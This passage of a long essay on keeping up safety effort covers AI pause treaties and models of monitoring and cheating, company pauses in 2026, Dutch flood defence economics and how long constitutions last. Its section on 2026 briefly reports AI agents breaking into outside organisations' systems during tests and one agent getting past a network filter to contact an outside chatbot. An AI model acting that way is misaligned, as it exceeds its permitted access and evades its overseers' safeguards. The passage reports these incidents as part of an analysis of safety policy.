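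Bostrom also suggests starting with measures far short of universal surveillance. Governments could require background checks in some biology laboratories, license amateur work, track key equipment and protect whistleblowers. They could leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. The American screening rule of November 2026 partly does this by making federally funded scientists buy from certified suppliers. A partial Panopticon would tag only people who had already aroused concern.

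These measures take away much less freedom, and they work best while a dangerous technique still needs specialists and unusual equipment. Bostrom warns that they protect against only some scenarios and that the protection "might be temporary". A government could plausibly vet the 250,000 capable people in the first row of the table, but not the 730 million sixty years later. If the skill kept spreading and no defence appeared, a society that relied on milder rules would have to keep extending them to more people. That is closer to the ever-rising vigilance that worried MacAskill's questioner than the Panopticon is.

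## A pause on frontier AI while computing power grows

Training a leading AI model still takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that are hard to hide, so a government that wants to restrict such training can start by monitoring the data centres rather than individual people. Two recent proposals rely on this to hold back the most dangerous AI research for years. Their aim is to delay **superintelligence**, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, until somebody knows how to keep it under control. Inspecting chips would be much like inspecting nuclear material, except that the computing needed for a given level of AI falls every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same.

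### Two plans for a long pause

The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published "Plan A" in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises it as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In the group's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without the plan.

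Under Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They then let AI companies advance under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. They pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts and resume it in 2040. During the pause, huge numbers of AI systems at that level work under guard on making their successors safe.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the plan, explains how inspections would work without either country having to trust the other. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres that use as much electricity as a small city, and move them to licensed sites that the other side's auditors can visit. The AI Futures Project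 estimates that this would account for 98.5% of all AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. In *Additional research for Plan A*, however, the group says it remains substantially uncertain about secret projects.

The monitoring might be cheap. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Spending would then remain a fixed share of construction costs, though the total would rise with each new data centre.

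The other proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would limit the number of arithmetic operations that anyone may use to train a model.

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
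| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned |

The upper limit is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about four times as many operations. People could go on using existing models, but anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the excess at a monitored site. The H100 is a leading AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first need constant physical access to the chips. Governments would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. To enforce the ban, they would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers.

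MIRI's treaty would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. The conditions for lifting it might include a record of solving AI safety problems over several years. Scher and colleagues think five years might not be enough.

Plan A has an end date because its supporters expect a longer deal to fail. *A short summary of AI 2040* warns that a permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that the risk of a secret project grows the longer a pause lasts. Astral Codex Ten cites the end of New START and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. The two groups agree on most of the dangers but disagree about whether a pause can be enforced for as long as safety research needs.

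### Why a fixed limit loosens

A limit of 10²⁴ operations restricts how much computing goes into a model, not what the model can do. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If efficiency improves by a factor of $r$ each year, then barring the same capability after $t$ years requires a limit of

$$L_t = \frac{10^{24}}{r^t}.$$

Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3 a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Anson Ho and colleagues. Ho and colleagues found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, or a yearly factor of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the factor was about 4.

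The last column of the table shows how long a run at the limit would take on 16 H100s, the most that anyone could keep without monitoring, if each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At the start, such a run would take four years.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Limit needed after five years | Time for 16 chips to reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10²⁴ | 4 years |
| 1.8 times | 5 × 10²² | 2.5 months |
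| 3 times | 4 × 10²¹ | 6 days |
| 4 times | 10²¹ | 34 hours |
| 6 times | 10²⁰ | 4.5 hours |

At a threefold gain, someone with a small unmonitored cluster could do in six days what would have taken four years when the treaty began. After a little over four years, the runs that most needed banning would be too small to require approval. If the treaty's numbers never changed, it would allow increasingly dangerous models every year, even though the written rule stayed the same.

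Lowering the limit would mean monitoring many more computers. To keep the original four-year delay, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 chips to a fifteenth of one chip. Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous too. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

This is Scher and colleagues' main reason for banning research as well as large training runs. If a ban cut the yearly gain from 3 times to 1.2 times, the limit would need to fall only to 4 × 10²³ after five years and to about 3 × 10²² after twenty. Governments could then keep the chip rules nearly constant for a long time and shift their effort to watching researchers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That number would be manageable at first, but it could grow if AI systems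 learned to do the research themselves. The draft treaty would therefore stop development before such systems exist.

Progress also sometimes comes in sudden jumps that an average doesn't show. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 7, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A similar discovery during a pause could make the limits obsolete before anyone had time to renegotiate them.

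Better methods also make hidden chips more valuable. If efficiency tripled every year, 1.5% of the original chips, kept in secret, could do after four years roughly what all of them could do at the start. Plan A also restricts dangerous research on algorithms, and its estimate of more than a decade depends on how well those restrictions work.

### Safety knowledge during a pause

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models what happens to both the danger and the enforcement during a pause. In his November 2026 paper *Agreements Have a Clock*, the monthly hazard is

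$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

$F$ is the capability of the most advanced model, on a scale from 0, for an AI that can automate the programming behind machine learning, to 1, for an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first term, $h(F)$, is the state risk of having a model of that capability in use. The second term is the transition risk of training a more capable model, where $\dot F$ is the rate at which capability advances. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, similar to the stock that let constant effort keep reducing the hazard indefinitely.

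A pause sets $\dot F$ to zero, so the transition risk disappears. The state risk remains, but it shrinks as researchers learn. Suppose each risk contributes 1% a month to the hazard before any safety knowledge exists. A pause then immediately cuts the hazard from 2% to 1%. At Gan's assumed rate of learning, $S$ grows by 0.086 a month, and the hazard falls to 0.36% a month after one year and 0.13% after two. Even an endless pause would carry a total risk of only about 11%, most of it in the first year.

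Laboratories could learn faster by moving computing power from capability research to safety. In Gan's scenario, this raises the safety share from 5% to 55%. His formula has diminishing returns, so learning becomes only 2.2 times as fast. That still lowers the hazard to about 0.1% per month after one year.

These figures depend heavily on how much protection safety research provides, which nobody has measured. In his paper on risk ceilings, Gan tests a rule with two conditions: the hazard must stay below a monthly ceiling, and no advance may come more than 12 months later than it would have without the rule. Without protection, the most capable model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times, which would take at least 17 months even with all the computing power. The rule allows development to last up to 30 months in total.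 If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings would take at least 34 months, and no policy could meet both conditions.

### Less time to catch a cheat

Cheating on the pause gets easier while the hazard falls. Gan supposes that two rival countries have paused and that one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader. As it gets closer, it has less left to copy and has to rely on its own research.

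Gan calls the time a country has to act on a secret advance the **response window**. For the leader, this is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its program. The gap in capability stays the same while both countries comply, but computing power doubles every six months. A follower that waits until month 24 to cheat has 16 times the computing power it had at the start of the pause and does research four times as fast, so it catches up in only 5.74 months.

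Gan works out how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive. He scores the outcomes for each country as follows.

| Outcome | Value to the country |
| --- | --- |
| It cheats and the other side does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It keeps pausing while the other side advances | 0.6 |

If the other side catches the cheat in time, it restarts too, and both countries end up in a race worth 1.0 to each. Let $m$ be the number of times a month that monitoring would be expected to uncover a continuing violation, and $w$ the response window in months. The chance of escaping detection for the whole window is $e^{-mw}$. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

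$$3.2\,e^{-mw} + 1.0\,(1-e^{-mw}) \le 2.5.$$

This requires at least a 32% chance of catching the cheat in time, or $mw \ge 0.383$. If the window halves, $m$ must double. Monitoring must be able to uncover a violation in about 31 months on average at the start of the pause, and in 15 months by month 24.

Countries will also refuse to join a pause if monitoring costs more than they gain from it. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, and Gan sets each country's monitoring cost at $27m$. The table compares this cost with the hazard, which falls at his assumed rate of safety learning.

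| Month of the pause | Hazard relative to the start | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 60% | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 36% | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 21% | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 13% | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. After that, both countries could still deter cheating, but neither would choose to. Their pause would fail even though both had complied and the leader was as far ahead as on the first day.

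The amount of monitoring more than doubles over two years, so vigilance rises in that sense. But monitoring as a share of computing power falls to about an eighth of its starting level. Gan assumes the price of monitoring stays fixed. If inspectors had to check every chip, the price would probably rise as the number of chips grew, and the agreement would end sooner.

### What would make a pause last longer

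Some terms of the agreement make a large difference in Gan's example, which has a planned pause of 36 months.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
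| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause itself safer, which makes cooperation worth more. Each country is then less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring. With monitoring at half the cost, the example stops at month 31.8 for a different reason, because the pause is then so close to its planned end that a country that cheated could not catch up before the leader restarted.

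All these dates depend on assumed inputs. Gan took the speed and danger of AI development from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and he says he has no evidence to guide the value he gives to national control of AI. He also assumes that a country benefits from briefly overtaking its rival. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still finishes first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

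The result also depends on how dangerous the countries think a race would be. The scores in the example imply a 40% chance of catastrophe if both race. When Gan substitutes the 80% risk from his own simulation, the leader would rather stay paused than restart, even after catching the follower cheating. Its threat to restart is therefore not believable, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After six months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough to make the threat believable, but cooperation then holds for only about four months, from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

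Deterring cheating is also a lower standard than preventing it. With a 32% chance of detection, a government that tried to cheat anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Keeping its chance of success below 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than three times what each country gains from cooperating. Leaders sometimes make bad bets, so a treaty that only makes cheating a bad bet may not be enough for a danger that could end everything.

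Extending the pause through the months after cooperation fails would also improve safety. In Gan's simulation, the risk of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% after a one-year mutual pause, 7% after two years and 2.3% after three. Those figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes. If the second country's development remains dangerous, even a two-year pause leaves a risk of 79%. If the danger does end when the first country finishes, a country deciding in month 19 whether to continue the pause would still have much to gain from it, but would no longer have the means to enforce the agreement.

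Plan A's pause would last five years, far past any date in the table. It could still work if monitoring turned out cheap, or if governments gave themselves more time to respond. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* suggests making progress reversible. Each side could hold a switch that disables the other's new chips, or build its data centres in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without starting a war. For example, the American centres might be in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada.

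Governments could also stop adding chips. The response window shrinks in Gan's model only because computing power grows, so with a fixed stock it would stay at 12 months. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* lists stockpiled computing power among the unsettled questions about a slowdown. Scher and colleagues consider dismantling both the chips and the factories. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose a milder plan so that people could keep using existing AI, but it gives inspectors more work.

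Algorithms could keep improving even if the number of chips were frozen. If open research kept making training more efficient, a secret project would benefit as surely as it would from new hardware. For a pause to need the same amount of monitoring every year, it would have to limit both chips and algorithmic progress.

### A constant ceiling on risk

Governments have less drastic choices at home. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four: a temporary pause on making models more capable, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, a rule that research must use older models, and a cap on the risk each company may create, for example 1% a month.

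A monthly cap holds the hazard constant, so companies must do more safety work as their models become more dangerous. But a cap of 1% a month is tolerable only for a short time. A single company at the cap would have a 17% chance of causing catastrophe within 18 months and a 70% chance within ten years. The cap also relies on outside assessors' estimates of the hazard.

A cap in one country can make the world less safe. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a monthly cap on risk cuts the leading country's chance of causing catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but if a rival keeps racing, the cap raises the worldwide risk from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous, which lets the rival catch up and build equally dangerous models with less safety knowledge.

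### What companies did in 2026

AI companies have faced the same problem without a treaty. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous models, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped the unconditional pledge. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, reasoning that a company that stops alone may fall behind.

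The model of competing companies in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives that reason some support. In it, three racing companies complete in 18 months a stage of development that would take 69 months under a common limit. Each company gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger it creates. If one company alone slows to the common pace, the others slow only part of the way, so the risk falls, but by much less than if all of them followed the limit. The company that dropped the pledge gave up that smaller reduction in risk, along with a fixed commitment that outsiders could judge it against.

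Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work later in the year. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests.

| When | What the company paused | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models | It resumed after two weeks |
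| August | OpenAI held back its largest planned training run | It started the run on 28 August |
| August | Anthropic paused its riskier training environments | The pause lasted several weeks |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | It said it would resume once it had enough additional safeguards |

The September pause followed another incident, in which an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot.

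The timing suggests that the companies acted mostly in response to the latest incident. They had tested and trained similar agents for months, but stopped only after the agents had reached outside systems. Written rules also played some part. Early in August, OpenAI paused internal work on its new model, Astra, wherever that work did not meet stricter controls, saying it could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical", the highest danger level in its own safety framework. That decision depended on what Astra might be able to do as well as on what other agents had already done.

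Stopping after an incident makes sense because engineers can repair the specific weakness it revealed before they continue. But incidents are a poor guide to how much effort to put into safety overall. If safeguards improve and incidents become rare, the reason to keep spending on safeguards weakens, as it did in the bomber force before the flight from Minot. Waiting for incidents also fails if the first one puts an AI permanently beyond human control.

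Some company leaders have asked for an industry-wide slowdown. Amodei argued in 2026 that slowing the growth of capabilities could give researchers another year or two for safety research and testing. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race in his model, because each company would still gain as much from going faster. In the model, even a rule that made every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would cut the risk of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%. The risk would be 4% if all the companies slowed to the pace that served them best as a group.

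## Dutch flood defence: eight centuries of rising effort

Dutch water boards, the local authorities that manage dikes and drainage, have existed since the thirteenth century, about ten times as long as anyone has guarded nuclear weapons. Their record shows that people can keep up expensive protection for centuries while the work keeps growing, and it gives some idea of why they carried on. It cannot show how to prevent a catastrophe that nobody survives, because floods do not threaten humanity.

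### Draining the land made it sink

Much of the western Netherlands was once peat bog, and farmers dug ditches to dry it out. Peat is mostly water and dead plants, so it shrinks as it dries and rots once air reaches it. The surface sinks until the field is wet again. The farmers then have to lower the water further, which makes the land sink more. At half a centimetre a year, a field would drop four metres in eight centuries.

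People also dug up peat for fuel and clay for building. According to *The Institutional Evolution of the Dutch Water Board Model*, this was already lowering the land in the eleventh and twelfth centuries, which made dikes necessary. By the fifteenth century many fields were waterlogged for much of the year, and people began using windmills to drain them.

Dikes created a drainage problem, according to a history by Kinderdijk, a site with many surviving windmills. Rain and groundwater collected behind the dikes and had to be lifted into the river. Windmills did this until steam engines, and then electric motors, replaced them. Water boards had at first aimed to keep the land dry enough in summer for one crop a year, but Flevolands Geheugen's *The Water Authorities of the Netherlands* notes that steam pumps let them control winter levels more strictly as well.

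The danger therefore grew partly because of the remedy. Drainage made the land usable but also lowered it, so flooding would be deeper if a dike broke. Safe, dry land also attracted people and property, so a flood would destroy more. The rising sea added to the danger.

Peat eventually stops sinking, because none is left above the water. Farmers can slow the sinking by keeping their fields wetter and accepting smaller harvests. That sacrifice would also count as safety effort, and it might spare later generations some pumping and dike building.

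### Who looked after the dikes

Landowners originally maintained the dikes themselves, with each farmer responsible for one stretch. *Water board (Netherlands)* quotes an old rule that whoever the water harms must keep it out. But because a farmer with a perfect dike could still be flooded through a neighbour's weak one, as Watersnoodmuseum's *The Netherlands Waterland* points out, somebody had to check everyone's work.

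Water boards did this through a regular inspection called the *schouw*. Summaries of old records published by Oud Leiden, a local history society, show that the boards around Leiden took it seriously. Officials wrote rules for one inspection in 1400. In 1401 the regional board settled a case against several local officials for carrying out an illegal inspection. In 1410 the local board at Alphen received permission to make its own inspection rules and impose fines of up to three pounds.

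From the fifteenth century, boards increasingly did the maintenance themselves and taxed landowners to pay for it. They could then spend the money where a dike was weakest, instead of relying on the farmer who owned that stretch.

The boards still have their own taxes, so flood defence does not have to compete with schools and hospitals for all of its money. In November 2026, the Hollandse Delta board south of Rotterdam raised its tax for 2027 by an average of 10%. Omroep Archipel's *Waterschap verhoogt belasting en stelt een deel van het werk uit* (2026) reports that a single tenant will pay €272, which is €24 more than in 2026. The board gave safety priority and postponed some other work to avoid a larger increase. Residents elect most board members every four years and can vote against such increases, but they also depend on the dikes for protection.

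There were once thousands of water boards, many of which covered only a few hundred hectares. They merged during the twentieth century until 26 were left in 2010, according to collective-action.info, and there are now 21. A larger board can employ engineers and share the cost of an expensive dike among more people. The boards also help pay for one another's projects. For each project in the current strengthening programme, the state pays 50%, all the boards together pay 40% and the board doing the work pays 10%, according to HDSR (2024), a paper from the Utrecht area's board.

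### When maintenance lapsed

Coastal Flanders had water boards from the thirteenth century, but they failed to protect it adequately in the late Middle Ages, and floods and losses of land continued until the end of the sixteenth century. The historian Tim Soens, who studied the region, thinks this may have been partly because large commercial farms on short leases replaced peasants who had owned their land.

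Short leases could weaken a farmer's incentive to maintain a dike. Suppose that skipping repairs saves him 100 coins but adds 1% a year to the chance of a flood that would cost him 1,000. Over 30 years the added chance is 26%, for an expected loss of 260 coins, so a farmer who plans to stay that long should do the repairs. A tenant with a six-year lease has an expected loss of only about 59 coins, so he does better by neglecting the dike. Tying the duty of maintenance to the land therefore works only if the person responsible expects to be there when the dike fails. Collective maintenance paid for by a tax reduces this problem because the tenant can no longer decide to skip the work.

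Large improvements often came only after a flood. For decades, engineers had proposed closing off the Zuiderzee, a large inlet of the North Sea. Parliament agreed in 1918, two years after a storm broke the dikes around the inlet.

Engineers had long built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder found no sign of an upper limit in the records, only that higher floods were rarer. A government committee reached the same conclusion a year later. The dikes in the southwest were still too low when a storm struck on 1 February 1953.

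### Calculating how high a dike should be

The 1953 flood killed over 1,800 people in the Netherlands, broke dikes in 67 places and covered more than 150,000 hectares. The government appointed the Delta Commission, which asked the mathematician David van Dantzig how high the dikes should be. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, van Dantzig (1956) weighed the cost of raising a dike against the floods it would prevent.

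Let $p_0$ be the present yearly chance that the water rises above the dike. Raising the dike by $X$ metres reduces that chance to $p_0e^{-\alpha X}$, where $\alpha$ measures how quickly higher floods become rarer. If $V$ is the loss from a flood, the expected yearly loss is $p_0e^{-\alpha X}V$. At an interest rate $\delta$, a fund of that amount divided by $\delta$ would cover the expected losses for ever. The total cost is therefore

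$$I_0 + kX + \frac{p_0e^{-\alpha X}V}{\delta},$$

where $I_0$ is the cost of starting work and $k$ is the cost of each extra metre. This total is lowest when the last centimetre costs exactly as much as it saves, which gives

$$X = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{\alpha\,p_0V}{\delta k}.$$

Van Dantzig's most cautious figures for central Holland included a loss of 10 billion guilders, a cost of 42 million guilders per metre of added height and a present flood chance of about 1 in 260 a year. His lowest value for $\alpha$ was 2.6, so each extra 27 centimetres halves the chance of a flood. With interest at 4%, the formula gives an optimal increase in dike height of about 1.6 metres, from 4.25 to 5.8 metres above the standard level, which reduces the chance of a flood to about 1 in 15,500 a year.

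The optimal dike height changes little even if the damage estimate is badly wrong. Doubling $V$ adds only 27 centimetres, and multiplying it by ten adds about 90. This was useful because van Dantzig did not know how to value human lives. In one calculation he doubled the loss to cover lives and the disorder after a flood, but he said the choice belonged to the authorities, not to scientists.

He then allowed for wealth growing by about 2% a year and the dikes sinking relative to the sea by perhaps 70 centimetres a century. With these included, he considered about 6 metres reasonably safe.

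### Why richer land needs safer dikes

The formula also gives the best chance of a flood once the work is finished:

$$p^* = \frac{\delta k}{\alpha V}.$$

If the property behind the dike doubles in value and building costs stay the same, the acceptable chance of a flood halves. The table applies this to a century in which wealth grows by 2% a year and the dike sinks by 70 centimetres.

| What people keep constant | Height added over the century | Chance of a flood | Expected yearly loss |
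| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The dike, with no height added | 0 | 6 times as high | 45 times as high |
| The chance of a flood | 0.7 metres | Unchanged | 7 times as high |
| The expected yearly loss | 1.5 metres | One seventh | Unchanged |

Van Dantzig planned to raise the dikes again later, but only to make up for sinking. He accounted for all future growth in wealth by making the first increase larger. The Dutch economist Carel Eijgenraam found this inconsistent, because anyone who reapplied van Dantzig's formula when the next increase was due would find richer land behind the dike and want to lower the chance of a flood further.

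In *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2006), Eijgenraam replaced the fixed flood chance with a fixed range for the expected yearly loss. The expected loss rises as the land gets richer and the dike sinks. When it reaches the top of the range, the board raises the dike enough to bring the loss back to the bottom. Eijgenraam compares this to restocking a warehouse of "safety-units".

The best time to raise the dike is when

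$$s^- - S^+ = \delta I,$$

where $s^-$ is the expected yearly loss just before the work, $S^+$ is the loss just after it and $I$ is the cost. In other words, the board waits until the yearly saving equals the interest on the money it will spend. Suppose each increase is 70 centimetres and costs €100 million, with interest at 4%. The board should act when the expected loss reaches about €4.8 million a year, which the work reduces to about €0.8 million. With the same growth and sinking as before, the next increase is due after about 48 years. By then the land is worth about 2.6 times as much, so the chance of a flood has to end up 2.6 times lower than after the previous increase.

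Eijgenraam's rule allows a smaller first increase than van Dantzig's because later generations will make further increases. He and several colleagues later proved that a regular cycle of such increases is optimal in a more general model.

The correction also makes a large difference over very long periods. At a steady 1 in 10,000 a year, a flood is eventually certain. If the yearly chance starts there but falls by 2% a year as wealth grows, there is a 99.5% chance that a flood never comes. Eijgenraam was trying to minimise costs, not to make the dikes last for ever, and the result holds only if wealth keeps growing and each generation keeps building. Over a thousand years, they would have to raise the dikes by almost 15 metres in total.

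Such dikes may become a growing burden. Raising a dike costs more when it is already high, because it also needs a wider base. Eijgenraam calculated how fast the economy must grow to keep flood costs from taking up a rising share of income. In central Holland, each extra centimetre made later work about 0.66% more expensive, and the water was rising by 0.6 centimetres a year relative to the land, so growth of $0.66\% \times 0.6$, or about 0.4% a year, would be enough. But for two other areas, under a high estimate of climate change, the economy would have to grow by 1.85% a year, and he could not be sure it would. In growth models of catastrophic risk, safety can also need a rising share of income, but for dikes, engineers can measure most of the inputs.

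### Standards for 2050

The Delta Commission's standards lasted for decades while the country grew richer. Eijgenraam recalculated van Dantzig's example fifty years later and found that events had followed its pessimistic scenario. The legal standard for central Holland, 1 in 10,000 a year, seemed too low.

In 2008 a second Delta Committee recommended making standards at least ten times stricter throughout the country to make up for growth since 1953, at an estimated cost of €11.5 billion. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* describes a study that compared costs and benefits for each area and found stricter standards worthwhile in only three regions. Tightening them everywhere would have wasted money on places where a flood would do less harm.

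Under new standards that took effect in 2017, nobody behind the dikes should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a flood each year, after allowing for evacuation (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat*, letter to parliament, 2026). About 11 million people live in areas open to serious flooding (Eijgenraam, 2009). If all of them faced exactly that risk, floods would kill an average of 110 people a year, probably in rare disasters that killed thousands. The standards are therefore stricter where one flood could kill many people, cause great economic damage or disable vital infrastructure.

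The standards already allow for expected growth up to 2050, and the government reviews them every 12 years. The ministry does not expect to change them often, even if the sea keeps rising, but says that meeting the same standards may then cost more.

Sometimes the required work also shrinks. After the latest review, the minister proposed relaxing the standard for one stretch of dike on the island of Terschelling from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 100 a year, because earlier calculations had underestimated how many islanders could reach safety. Local politicians were worried, but the minister replied that money spent on unnecessary protection there could not go to dikes that urgently needed it.

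All the main flood defences must meet the standards by 1 January 2050. Of the 1,400 kilometres of dike that needed strengthening, 230 met the standards by January 2026. The strengthening programme has run since 2014, so to finish on time the water boards will have to strengthen almost 50 kilometres a year, more than twice their pace so far. Deltaprogramma, the national plan for flood protection and fresh water, estimates that 80% of people had the basic level of protection in 2020 and that 83% will have it in 2030, which leaves 17% still to be protected in the last twenty years.

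The size of the job is uncertain. Documents from the two houses of parliament, Tweede Kamer (2023) and Eerste Kamer (2025), show that officials estimated it at 1,500 kilometres before the new standards, about 2,000 in 2023 and 1,400 after a closer look. The expected cost is €14 billion to €23 billion, but only about €12 billion is available. Hoogwaterbeschermingsprogramma (2025), an agreement between the state and the boards, says that costs are rising faster than inflation and postpones until 2030 the decision on extra money for the years after 2036.

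The boards have shown some willingness to pay more. In December 2024 all 21 said they intended to add €1.25 billion between 2030 and 2036, on top of the almost €1.6 billion they already owed, according to their association, Unie van Waterschappen (2024). They expected the state to match the extra amount.

Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns*, reports that the Netherlands spends about 1% of its national income, or just over €11 billion a year, on flood defences, fresh water and adapting to the climate. The government's delta commissioner, Co Verdaas, said in September 2026 that this must rise to at least 2%, and that even then some damage would be unavoidable. In Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026), he also called for changes in how people use the land. Deltaprogramma (2026) expects the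 storm surge barriers, some of which the country built in response to the 1953 flood, to reach the end of their lives in the second half of this century.

### Floods give second chances

Van Dantzig assumed in his calculation that after a flood, people would repair the dike within a year and carry on. He saw that this assumption would fail if the damage was too great for anyone to reclaim the land. At some point the loss would jump, and in a still worse disaster "the whole national existence becomes impossible". He could estimate neither the chance of such a disaster nor its cost, so he left it out. A global catastrophe from which nobody recovers would be the same kind of disaster for the whole world.

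The Dutch have also had many reminders of why they pay for flood defence. Someone who lives behind a modern dike for 50 years will probably never see it fail, but a country with many dikes sees failures more often than any one village does. If 200 stretches of dike each had a 1 in 3,000 chance of failing in a year, and failed independently, one would fail about every 15 years. People elsewhere in the country could learn from it. Attention can fade after long success, as it did in the American bomber force, but a small flood can restore it without destroying the country.

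A single worldwide pathogen release offers no such sample of separate failures. Efforts to prevent one also lack the close link between paying and being protected that keeps the members of a water board cooperating. A farmer who pays for a dike keeps his own fields dry and can see whether his neighbour has done the same. A country that polices its laboratories mostly protects foreigners, and its own people remain exposed to laboratories elsewhere.

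Near misses may partly replace small disasters in prompting stronger flood protection. In early 1995 the Dutch authorities evacuated about 250,000 people because river dikes seemed likely to break. The dikes held, but the high water of 1993 and 1995 led engineers to revise their flood risk estimates, and the government began a large programme to give the rivers more room. The second Delta Committee also asked for stricter standards without a Dutch flood having prompted it.

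These responses came from a country that had already built its flood institutions and remembered the 1953 flood. Before that flood, the government had known for more than a decade that the highest recorded water level was not a safe limit, but the dikes had stayed too low.

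## Constitutions, treaties and AI guardians: making an institution last

Few institutions have lasted as long as the Dutch water boards. Even national constitutions, which are usually meant to be permanent, tend to last only a couple of decades. Anyone who wants inspectors to watch laboratories or warheads for centuries has to expect the inspectorate, the law behind it and perhaps the state itself to end eventually.

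### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, recorded when every independent country adopted, amended, suspended or replaced its constitution between 1789 and 2006. They counted 792 constitutions, 192 of them still in force. To include those 192, whose final ages are still unknown, they used survival analysis. For each age, this method estimates the chance that a constitution that has lasted that long will end within the year.

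Half of all constitutions end by the age of 18, and only 19% last 50 years. A later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives the halfway point as 19 years. That corresponds to an average risk of about 3.6% a year, and if the risk stayed at that level, 1 constitution in 38 would last a century. The risk seems to fall after about 50 years, but this is hard to measure because so few constitutions last that long. Old constitutions can still end, as when Sweden replaced its 165-year-old one in 1974.

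The average lifespan of a constitution ranges from 10 years in Africa and 12 in Latin America to 32 in Western Europe. Jones, a law lecturer at the University of Liverpool, found a mean of 43 years for Western Europe, the United States and Canada together.

Elkins and colleagues think the main threat to a constitution is a leader whose plans it blocks. Brazil's 1934 constitution, for example, barred President Getúlio Vargas from running again in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. A leader who can get the rules amended has less reason to abolish them. The data fit this explanation. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. The comparison controls for wars, coups, wealth and several other influences, but it cannot rule out that countries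 with calmer politics choose easier amendment rules.

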